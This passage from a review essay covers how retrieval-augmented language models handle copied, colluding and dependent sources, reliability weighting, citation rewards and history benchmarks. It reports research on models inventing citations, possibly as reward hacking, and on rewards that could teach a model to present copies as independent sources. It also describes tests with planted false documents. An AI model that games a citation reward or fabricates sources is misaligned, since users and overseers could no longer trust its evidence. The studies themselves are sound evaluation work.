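The filter worked well against copies, and with it phi4 accepted only about two points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted ten points fewer, because copies had also been leading it to accept true claims. The results for reprints are somewhat too favourable, since the researchers had used the same text comparison to find those chains. In a separate test, the filter recognised 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might. The results for rewrites are not inflated in this way, but they rest on only 20 original articles with ten rewrites of each kind.

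An earlier simulation included the Gemini models and used the detectors' measured error rates instead of running the detectors on articles. The filter reduced acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points in that simulation. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least, because removing the second and third reports makes little difference when the model already accepts the claim after the first.

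Metales and colleagues also tried doing without the judge and accepting any claim that appeared in two separate chains. This blocked every true claim with only one source, which was half the true claims in the simulation. It also let many false claims through, because a missed copy looks like a second source. If the detector recognises each copy with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of missing at least one of k copies is

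1 − rᵏ = 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

The rule accepted 57% of the copied false claims in the simulation, as the formula predicts. Someone spreading a false claim could beat the rule by publishing more copies. On the real articles, with a better detector, the rule accepted only 1% of false claims spread through reprints, but 45% of those in rewrites with invented details and 99% of those from colluding sources.

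### Rewrites and collusion

Comparing sequences of words does not work on text that a language model has reworded. When Llama 3.2, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote 200 articles, the text comparison linked none of the rewrites to their originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on content. For an earlier report o and a later report r, they calculate

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

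where E(x) is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in report x. The numerator counts the items in r that do not appear in o. If N, the entity novelty, is below 0.4, the program treats r as a copy. Suppose the encyclopaedia entry on the Donation contains ten such items and eight of them are also in Coleman's introduction. Its novelty is 0.2, so the program would link it to Coleman even if the two had no sentence in common.

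The test assumes that a reporter who investigates an event usually finds something new, such as another witness, while a rewriter keeps the original's facts. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's. Among 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had classed as independent reports of the same event, it wrongly linked only one. When the researchers asked phi4 to invent a few names, figures and quotations, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

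It did much worse on ordinary journalism, recognising only 11 (17%) of 63 pairs of real articles that came from the same source, such as a press release or an agency story. Journalists who rework an agency story usually add names and figures, so the result looks new. The simpler comparison of word sequences was better at separating these pairs from independent reports, because some journalists keep long passages of the original. Neither test measures what an article asserts, so the names and dates in two reports may match perfectly even if a minister confirms a story in one and denies it in the other.

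Collusion defeats both tests because two outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately share no text, and each can supply its own details. The filter left phi4's acceptance of colluding reports almost unchanged, at 61% compared with 62% without it. The colluders are not independent in the historian's sense, because both accounts come from one plan, but the plan leaves few traces in the articles. Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, ownership, publication timing and shared mistakes. Ownership and timing could expose some colluders. A historian would also ask whether the two outlets had the same reason to lie, which no measure of similarity can establish.

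### Several papers from one trial

Scientific papers can depend on one another without sharing any wording. A clinical trial often produces a main report and further papers on subgroups, side effects or longer-term results. These papers all describe the same patients, so if the trial's result was a fluke, they may all reflect it. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link the papers from a trial and treat them as one study, while keeping useful information from each.

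*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. One claim in the test is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines, and the initial evidence for it is the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The model then had two tasks, in separate conversations.

1. For recognition, it saw a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a different trial, ARISE, and chose the one that was independent of the initial evidence.
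2. For aggregation, it saw the initial evidence with one added paper, judged the claim, and recorded whether it had independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all 10 recognition calls, but in all 5 aggregation calls it recorded the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration. It did the same with papers on an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. It gave no extra credit in any of 45 control calls, which added either an exact repeat or nothing new, so repetition alone does not explain the error. Qwen3-4B showed the same gap between recognition and aggregation on two of the three topics, and Ministral-3-8B showed it on one. Many of the smaller models' other answers were unusable because they did not follow the required format.

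The recognition task is easier in one respect, because it directs the model's attention to the relationship between the papers. The aggregation task also required the model to judge whether the papers were independent, but this was one field among several. Because the two tasks took place in separate conversations, the study does not show whether a model would aggregate correctly if it first had to state which papers came from the same trial.

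Krishna and colleagues also tested a more direct remedy, adding study identifiers to the papers and instructing the model to combine the evidence by trial. On two further topics, HIV treatment and lung cancer, this reduced GPT-5.5's errors from 4 of 5 calls to none. GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trials in every call, so the instruction did not simply make it more sceptical. Ministral-3-8B's errors on lung cancer fell from five to none. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error in all five calls on both topics, with or without the remedy.

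These results come from very few cases. Five calls with the same input show that an answer is stable, but they don't show that the error is common, and only five topics test shared trials in isolation. The grouping experiment also supplied the identifiers. In ordinary use, a system would have to find them in a trial registry or infer from the text that two papers describe the same patients.

### Paraphrases of one document

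*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) directly compares repetition with additional evidence. The GroupQA dataset contains 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then gave the model a growing number of documents that opposed its answer. These were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table gives the share of questions on which the model changed its answer.

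| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases. Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus. An ideal reader should gain almost nothing from paraphrases of one document after the first.

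The detailed results are more mixed. When different documents did change an answer, it took fewer of them, 1.3 to 1.5 on average compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two texts, and paraphrases were more persuasive when there were more. The different documents may have run out first, since the limit was ten texts but the questions have fewer than five documents per side on average. Different web pages are also not necessarily independent, and Naphade did not check whether some had copied others.

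Paraphrases also lost some of their influence when the models started with one document on each side. The models changed their answers less often in this setup. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents kept more of their effect than paraphrases did, but in some smaller models paraphrases remained stronger.

### Exact repeats of one message

An experiment with exact repeats points the other way. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models arithmetic problems together with a tool message that reported a wrong answer. The same message appeared once, twice, four times or eight times in a row. They measured

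shift = ln(odds with the messages) − ln(odds without them),

where the odds compare the wrong answer with the right one. If a model treated every repeat as new, independent evidence, eight messages would produce eight times the shift of one.

| Model | One message | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
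| Gemma 4 31B | 14.6 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 45.6 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.6 | 25.2 | 26.9 | 28.6 |

None of the nine models came close to that. In four of them, including the first three in the table, eight messages had less effect than one. Gemma 4 E4B was the clearest exception, with a shift that grew by 6.0, multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by about 400. Even the smaller increase for Qwen3-8B multiplies them by nearly 40. Kawada and Kellis describe the repeats as "largely discounted", which is accurate relative to the first message, but the repeats still affected some models.

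The models discounted repeats but were not sceptical of the first wrong message, which alone multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by at least two million in every model. A second message with different wording or from a different channel, such as a user's remark after a tool's report, increased those odds further, but by less than it would have alone.

Models were misled more often when the outlet's name, the wording or the publication changed between repetitions of the same evidence, which helps reconcile the experiments. When Kawada and Kellis kept both the wording and the apparent source the same, most models largely ignored the repeats. GPT-5.5 likewise ignored exact repeats of a medical paper, and Llama 3.2 ignored three copies from one outlet. A reader would expect a new name or new wording from an independent witness, but a copyist can easily supply either.

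This explanation does not account for every result. Three identical copies from one outlet influenced phi4, and two identical tables from one social media account swayed Schuster and colleagues' models. Those models had to choose between conflicting tables, while Kawada and Kellis's could work out a sum themselves. No study has varied the wording, the apparent source and the type of question together on the same models.

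### People and dependent testimony

People also have difficulty acting on what they know about dependence. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025) asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that had an even chance of being arson. An expert called Eric reported that it was arson. Of the two other experts available, Robert had read Eric's report before writing his own and Jimmy had not. The study varied whether these two experts worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence as he did or something new, and whether they agreed with him.

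Participants generally said they would rather see Jimmy's report than Robert's. The preference was strongest when both experts worked for Eric's company and examined the same evidence. It disappeared when both came from other companies and examined different evidence, and more people then considered the two reports equally valuable. But after reading the reports, participants changed their estimates of the likelihood of arson by about the same amount for Robert as for Jimmy. Whether an expert agreed with Eric affected these estimates much more than whether he had read Eric's report.

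This resembles GPT-5.5's gap between recognising a shared trial and allowing for it, although the tasks differ. Robert gave his own expert opinion rather than copying Eric's, so his report deserved some weight even though he had read Eric's. Participants also read both reports and, when judging Jimmy's, had to imagine that they had not seen Robert's. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden a difference. They add that dependence may be harder to take into account in an unfamiliar subject like fire investigation than in, for example, gossip at work.

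## How can source criticism be built into a retrieval system?

A model may correctly identify two papers as reports of the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. To prevent such errors, a designer can make each of the historian's questions a separate step that the model cannot skip, or train the model to cite and weigh sources better by itself.

### Finding sources before interpreting them

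*HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to build a retrieval system on historical method. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann tested their design on 102,189 articles from the West German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, published from 1950 to 1979, and asked how public hopes and fears about computers and automation had changed.

German historians have long separated *Heuristik*, the search for sources, from interpretation. An ordinary RAG system uses one question for both, while HistoRAG separates them. The historian first describes a part of the archive, such as press coverage of automation and unemployment from 1950 to 1970. The system returns passages with their title, date, issue number and web address, and the historian accepts or rejects them. The historian then moves the chosen passages to a second stage and asks a model an interpretive question about only those,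 for example how the vocabulary for computers shifted.

The search also has a quota for each period. With six five-year windows and 20 passages per window, the system returns 20 passages from 1950–1954 even if the 120 passages most similar to the query all date from the 1970s. Without the quota, similarity search favors some periods over others because vocabulary changes. *Der Spiegel* wrote about the "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain) in the 1950s, the "Computer" by the late 1960s and "EDV" (electronic data processing) in the 1970s. Passages from years with heavy coverage also fill the top of the list.

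To measure the effect of vocabulary, the researchers ran searches without windows, using the typical words of one decade at a time, and took the 50 most similar passages. Searches with 1950s words returned 48% of their passages from the 1950s, twice that decade's share of the corpus. Searches with 1970s words returned 72% from the 1970s and none from the 1950s. Combining the words of all three decades spread the results more evenly, with 28% of passages from the 1950s, 38% from the 1960s and 33% from the 1970s. However, only 4.2% came from 1950–1954, a period with 10.9% of the corpus.

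Windows correct this by design. The articles they added had a mean similarity of 0.703, compared with 0.753 for the articles they replaced. The experiment does not show whether a historian would draw better conclusions from the new set. Equal quotas can also mislead, because they hide how much more the magazine wrote about computers in some years than in others. A historian who wants to measure that difference should count articles instead.

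After the search, an LLM judge scores each passage from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian has written. For the question about hopes and fears, the judge gives the highest scores to passages that discuss those feelings explicitly, contain the voices of people affected or represent public debate. The judge must give reasons from the text before it gives a score, so the historian can read the reasons and overrule the score.

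Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for 120 passages from readers' letters with the passages' similarity to the query. The rank correlation was 0.275, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A 1956 text, "Rationalisierer raus" (rationalisers out), was among the least similar because it mentioned rationalisation rather than computers. Gemini gave it 9 out of 10 for its account of workers' fear of automatic machinery.

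The correlation of 0.275 probably understates the relation somewhat. Nearly all the similarities lay between 0.733 and 0.808, and 87.5% of the passages scored 8 or more. Such narrow ranges tend to weaken a correlation. The figure also does not show that the judge was right, since no historian scored the same passages. Four models ranked a smaller set of 30 letters in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but they may make the same mistakes. Their absolute scores differed widely. Mistral Large never gave less than 5, even to letters it described as irrelevant, so a rule such as "keep everything above 7" would select different letters with each model.

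Older methods such as keyword search remain useful. A keyword search found 163 readers' letters that mentioned computing, and HistoRAG's semantic search found 134 letters, but only 21 were in both sets. The semantic search added 26 clearly relevant letters that used none of the keywords. It also missed 142 letters that the keyword search found, and preliminary scoring suggests that most of those were relevant too.

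These tests leave out much of source criticism. Every passage came from one magazine's own archive, so the researchers did not have to ask whether any of them was genuine. The judge assessed relevance and was not instructed to consider whether a letter-writer knew the facts. The tests also did not consider whether the letters were independent of one another. Models that summarised the selected letters placed a change of mood in 1964, though the researchers treat these summaries as proposals for a historian to check. Several of the letters responded to a single *Spiegel* cover story from that year. Letters that were prompted by one article and chosen for print by one group of editors are weak evidence of a change in the wider public. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann also have not yet tested whether the two-stage design helps working historians or only slows them down.

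### Balance between voices

A large source can crowd out small ones. *ORDER* (2026) describes a collection from 1887 in which the debates of the French Chamber of Deputies are more than 30 times as large as two Paris newspapers combined. In a basic system, the debates supplied 80.6% of the top three results even for questions whose answers were only in the newspapers. A quota for each source would correct this, just as HistoRAG's quota for each period keeps decades with many documents from crowding out those with few.

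The effect of a wider range of sources on the answer is harder to measure. In *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) collected documents about Napoleon Bonaparte in English, French and Dutch. They put ten questions to three Qwen3 models and compared the answers with and without retrieval. The answers hardly differed by the usual measures of textual similarity, but their semantic frames, which record how a text presents an event and the people in it, shifted substantially. Without retrieval, the models gave much the same perspective in every language. Retrieval made the perspectives more varied, and its effect differed between languages.

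Mahadeshwar and colleagues conclude that retrieval changes the perspective of an answer, so it does more than add facts. But they tested only ten questions and one family of models, which is a small basis for that conclusion, and varied answers are not necessarily better. Documents from several countries at war may contribute several kinds of propaganda. They may also depend on one another, for example if a Dutch newspaper translated a French army bulletin. A system that balances languages therefore still has to look for copies.

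### Recording why a source was chosen

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann avoid agents, which plan and run their own searches, because historians cannot contest decisions they cannot see. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) uses an agent but has it leave a record. It works on the same kind of material as *ORDER* and returns a ranked list of documents for a historian to read.

1. A model splits the question into smaller ones, each aimed at one collection, such as the parliamentary debates or a particular newspaper.
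2. Keyword search and semantic search each propose documents, and a program merges the two lists.
3. The agent reads the passages, runs further searches, and accepts, rejects or holds each passage. It gives a reason of up to 120 characters for every acceptance.
4. When it has finished searching, it reconsiders the passages on hold in the light of everything it has accepted.
5. The system ranks documents by the number of smaller questions that led to their acceptance, and a model uses the recorded reasons to order ties.

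The test had 1,752 questions about 3,386 documents from 1887, many of them with scanning errors. The measure was

recall at 10 = relevant documents among the first ten results / all relevant documents.

| System | All questions | Questions comparing viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 64.3% | 18.0% |
| Semantic search | 73.4% | 30.2% |
| HippoRAG 2, which links documents in a graph | 73.7% | 32.3% |
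| TRACE | 85.6% | 67.4% |

When the researchers added the system's components one at a time, splitting the question helped most, raising the overall result by about nine percentage points. The option to hold a passage, the component closest to a historian's suspended judgement, added only half a point and slightly lowered recall on the comparative questions.

The record also gives reasons only for accepting documents, although reasons for rejecting them would be the most useful. Of the relevant documents that TRACE missed, 36.8% had been found but judged irrelevant, the largest single cause of error. A historian checking the stored reasons would not come across these documents.

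When several smaller questions lead to the same document, Bian and colleagues describe that document as convergent evidence from separate investigations. The convergence is evidence that the document is relevant, but the document is still only one source. The investigations are also not fully separate, because each one passes a summary of its confirmed facts to the next.

TRACE costs about $0.02 per question with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A question takes about 34 model calls and nearly three minutes if the system handles one at a time. Researchers at six institutions have had access since March 2026, but Bian and colleagues have not yet tested whether the record increases experts' trust or saves them any checking.

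### Ranking by reliability

HistoRAG and TRACE leave the reliability of a source to the historian. A system for the general public has no historian, so Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put a reliability weight into the ranking formula:

score(q, d) = similarity(q, d) × λ(s),

where s is the type of source that document d comes from. They set the weights by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

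Suppose a search about a drug interaction returns a blog post and a journal article.

| Document | Similarity | Rank before | Weight | Weighted score | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 0.84 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 2 |
| Journal article | 0.72 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 1 |

If the blogger had managed to label the post as peer-reviewed, it would score 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.798 and return to first place.

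These weights affect the ranking more than they might appear to, because a blog post can outrank a journal article only if its similarity is more than 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 times as high. In HistoRAG's test on readers' letters, the highest similarity was only 1.1 times the lowest. With scores that close, the formula would mostly sort documents by type, and similarity would matter only within a type or between types with nearly equal weights. An eyewitness's account on a forum would rank below almost any news report, including one that had copied it, and a letter with no recorded type would rank even lower.

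Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tried the method on 120 health documents and ten queries. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, whatever its source. The gain therefore suggests that the document types the method weighted highly were also more often on topic in this collection, which may not be true in others.

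Ten of the 120 documents were planted and contained false medical claims. The top five results for the ten queries made 50 places in total, and planted documents took 16 of them before weighting and 14 afterwards. Four queries improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the weights sometimes pushed harmless documents of a low-rated type out of the top five and let a planted one move up.

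This was a favourable case because every planted document had a low-weight label. Planted documents with falsely respectable labels were harder to suppress. The researchers call their results exploratory and ran no significance tests, which is reasonable with ten queries. The method takes very little compute, but someone has to label every document correctly.

### Training models to cite well

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a citation reward for long research reports that checks whether citations lead to retrieved passages and whether those passages support the claims. The reward doesn't measure the quality of the source, so a model could get the full citation reward for citing a forgery.

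Some rewards also count citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), one part of the reward is

R = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n),

where Q measures whether the citations are valid and attached to meaningful claims, d measures how evenly they are spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct valid citations divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. If Q is 1 and d stays the same, going from one citation to six adds 0.2 × 5/6, or about 0.17. Six reprints of one agency story would earn as much as six independent reports. Other parts of the reward score the content of the answer, which limits the damage.

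Rewards based on people's approval have a similar weakness. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations attracted them almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Experts are more careful. Researchers who compared answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

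*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those comparisons, made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. After controlling for answer length and differences in content, it found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in source diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Four LLM judges, which could not open the sources, favoured diversity more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Diversity here measures how widely the citations are spread across works, not whether those works depend on one another.

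A reward for citing could in principle teach a model to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in 12 open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models were versions of three base models, which had learned only to predict text, saved after each stage of further training. Naboulsi gave them 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine, with and without a request for at least two citations.

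| Versions | Answers with an invented citation: question only | Answers with an invented citation: citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking the trained versions for a longer answer, without mentioning citations, gave a rate of about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. The base models' figures were low partly because these models often ignored the request and cited nothing. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which invented more citations when asked for them, as the trained versions did. The study's LLM judge also tended to label some real citations as invented, so the absolute rates may be too high.

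Naboulsi then trained a simple evaluator that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final version's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the evaluator was rewarding quantity. A developer who used such an evaluator as a reward would reinforce the behaviour that produced the inventions.

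That does not establish that rewards caused these models to invent references. Most of the increase came in the first stage of further training, when a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The models may have learned to follow instructions, and a model told to supply two references will invent them if it has no real ones to give. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

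### Rewards closer to the historian's questions

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) directly reward independence between sources in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check, and found that 33.2% cited several web addresses that led back to a single original.

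Their judge works through up to six questions about an answer:

1. Does the main claim have a relevant citation?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources have separate origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict among the retrieved documents?
5. Does it state the agreement without exaggeration or, if there is a conflict, attribute each side to its source?
6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency?

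The label y is the number of the first question that the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none, and the reward is (y − 1)/6. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as the judge, and used its scores to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as a separate judge, the mean label on 512 test cases rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

This is the best evidence so far that training can improve a model's handling of dependent and conflicting sources. It does not show that the answers became more accurate, because the reward includes no check of the facts. The scale also conflicts with historical practice when all the retrieved evidence has a single origin. No truthful answer can then get past question 3, so its reward is at most one third, whereas a historian would accept an answer that openly relies on Thucydides alone for a fact. A model could therefore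 earn a higher reward by presenting copies as separate sources, a risk that Zhao and colleagues recognise and monitor.

Other projects train models for different parts of the historian's work. *SOAR* (2026) rewards a model when each reasoning step matches the origin the model declares for it, either the retrieved evidence or its own memory. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a model for finding the work that a published author cited at a given point, which teaches it to find suitable sources but also to repeat the author's mistakes. *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) includes an LLM judge's credibility score in its reward, so the trained model could learn any bias the judge has about familiar names.

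Training can also improve a model's choice of which sentences need a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) found that models too rarely chose sentences with numbers or people's names, and that training on human choices improved their choices by an average of 5.76%.

### A pipeline in six steps

A designer could combine these methods with the checks from earlier sections, though the evidence comes from tests of single steps, mostly in different systems. The five pages about the Donation of Constantine show what each step would do.

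**The system keeps metadata with each passage.** When it splits a document, it stores the author, date, publisher, edition and web address with every piece, along with any warning in the heading. A passage from the translation would still carry the label "forgery" if the page had one. Later steps depend on this information, and HistoRAG could not enforce its time windows without dates. There is less evidence that showing metadata to a model improves its answers, and false labels and dates have misled models in several experiments. Storing metadata is cheap, but describing a poorly catalogued archive takes people a long time.

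To check a document's origin, the system tests its address, looks up corrections and retractions, verifies any signature and compares the document with catalogue records. A library catalogue would identify the Donation of Constantine as a forgery even if the web page did not. Automatic checks are good at establishing whether a page exists but much weaker at establishing whether a document is genuine. Checking requires a few lookups per document, plus a person's time for the unclear cases.

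The system has to **group copies** before it selects its top few passages, or copies may take all the places. The encyclopaedia entry and the travel blog would join Coleman's group, which would leave room for Renna. In Metales and colleagues' tests, such a filter worked well against reprints but not against collusion. Keeping the copies in the group is better than deleting them, since the program may have grouped them wrongly. Comparing every pair among n passages takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 190 for 20 passages and 7,140 for the 120 that HistoRAG might return. A simple program can make these comparisons without calling a language model.

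**The system can attach a background note to a source.** For a publisher, this is a media background check. For a scholar such as Coleman, it could record that his dating relies largely on Scheffer-Boichorst. Readers preferred answers that used such notes, but models leave out most of the facts when they write the notes, so a person should review those on sources that the system uses often. Each new note takes several searches, though the system can reuse it until the facts change.

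The model weighs its sources by recording, for each important statement, who could have known it, what interest they had and which other groups agree. A fixed weight for the type of source should count only when nothing more specific is available. The evidence for fixed weights is poor, because they removed only two of the 16 planted documents. Written criteria have some support, since models applied HistoRAG's relevance criteria consistently and a rule for weighing sources helped one model use the sources' track records. Neither result shows that a model can judge the reliability of ordinary web pages well. Assessing every passage separately is the most expensive part of the pipeline, because a search like HistoRAG's can require up to 120 assessments. TRACE's 34 calls cost two cents, which suggests that these assessments are affordable for research, but they would probably be slow for a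 chatbot.

A retrieval system can show disagreements in its answers by naming the source of each contested statement and giving the other side, which it has to search for. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, searched Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation, removed overlapping sentences and had five models judge the claim. Adding the negated search usually improved accuracy a little. For example, with Google as the source, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on scientific claims rose from 55.0% to 60.7%.

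Merging the three sources raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4% on one set of disputed public claims, but lowered it from 41.5% to 32.0% on a set of political statements. Wikipedia and PubMed were poor sources for those statements, and more evidence can make an answer worse if the system does not weigh it first.

Biswas and Uzuner also show users how confident the model is when it judges the claim from each source separately, and they treat similar confidence as a sign of agreement. Users need to see the verdicts as well, because a model can be equally confident that one source supports a claim and that another refutes it. Biswas and Uzuner did not test whether the display helps users. The method doubles the number of searches and adds a model call for each source. For the Donation, one more search for other proposed dates might be enough to find Renna's wider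 range.

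## How would one test source criticism as a whole?

The tests that provide evidence for each step of such a pipeline cover only a few of the historian's questions. The table compares eleven existing tests on six criteria.

| Test | Existence | Support | Faithful citation | Authenticity | Reliability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALLMARK asks checkers to find faulty references | yes | | | | | |
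| SourceCheckup opens cited pages and compares them with medical answers | yes | yes | | | | |
| ALCE checks whether cited passages support each statement | | yes | | | | |
| ForceBench asks judges to spot claims that are stronger than their passage | | yes | | | | |
| Abbas and colleagues change a fact in the passages and see whether the answer follows | | | yes | | | |
| Chen and colleagues plant invented pages in search results | | | | yes | | |
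| Vykopal and colleagues rate assistants' sources and check statements against them | | yes | | | yes | |
| Schuster and colleagues set different kinds of source against each other, then repeat one | | | | | yes | yes |
| Metales and colleagues show a judge several copies of one report | | | | | | yes |
| Krishna and colleagues give models two papers from one trial | | | | | | yes |
| Zhao, Hao and colleagues put six questions to an answer with several sources | | yes | | | yes | yes |

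None of these tests covers more than three criteria, and those for faithful citation and authenticity each cover only one. But the criteria depend on one another. For example, a forged document cannot corroborate anything, so a model has to decide whether each document is authentic before it counts witnesses.

### How researchers test people

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, Wineburg (1991) had eight historians and eight able high-school students think aloud while reading eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first of the American Revolutionary War. They then ranked the documents by trustworthiness. The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for the students.

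The historians ranked a passage from a school textbook last, below an extract from a novel. In the textbook passage, the American militia stood their ground, which contradicted the accounts from both sides. One of the best students ranked the same passage first because it was "just reporting the facts", and his response was not unusual.

Knowledge of the period does not explain the gap. Two students could identify more names and terms from the Revolution than one of the historians. A medievalist who knew only a third of them still asked what the author of a letter wanted from its readers. A test therefore has to separate source criticism from factual recall.

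*Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites* (2012) lists the three habits Wineburg identified: looking first at a document's source, comparing documents, and placing each in its time and setting. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, used the same documents with seven teachers and six students and concluded that both groups lacked the skills for this kind of inquiry.

When a model receives the attribution and the text in one prompt, researchers cannot measure reading order in the same way, but they can change the attribution and see whether the verdict changes, as Schuster and colleagues did.

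Historians do less well on the web. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. In another, they judged minimumwage.com, which looks like a research site but comes from a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. The table gives the average scores for the participants' conclusions.

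| Group | The College (0–2) | The Academy (0–2) | minimumwage.com (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Students | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The fact-checkors left the College's page after 32 seconds on average to look up what others had written about the organisation, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Most of the historians stayed on the page and read it closely. Seven of the ten mentioned the article's references as a sign of quality, and five would not choose between the two sites. Sixty percent of the students thought the College was more reliable. In a later book, reviewed on Oregon State University's blog in 2023, Mike Caulfield and Wineburg argue that checklists for judging websites direct readers to signals that anyone can easily produce.

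Both tasks used sites with a misleading appearance, so the scores do not show how often historians misjudge sites in ordinary browsing. They do suggest that fact-checkers are the better human baseline for a system with web search, and historians for one limited to a fixed set of documents. A full test would need both settings, because a model that receives five passages and no search tool cannot read laterally.

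### Models on history examinations

Many history benchmarks for models mainly test knowledge. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, from 2024, seven models answered four-choice questions about past societies. They scored from 33.6% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 46% (GPT-4 Turbo), compared with 25% for guessing.

HistBench, which *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced, is closer to historical research. Its 414 questions cover 29 languages and can require reading a manuscript or checking evidence across sources. GPT-4o answered 18.6% of them correctly on the first attempt. HistAgent, which gives GPT-4o tools for archive search, translation and image reading, answered 27.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

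Newer models do very well on school history exams. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

Some of the models' few failures were in source criticism. On one question about the order of several sources, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (six of the eight) compared what the sources described and ignored when their authors were writing. On another, about which of three documents was created first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero in all three attempts, despite having the highest total. An average over a whole examination can hide such failures because these questions carry few of the marks.

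Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, set much harder questions, about the examinations that selected China's civil servants for some 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 scoring criteria, an average of 27 per question. An answer's score is

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available).

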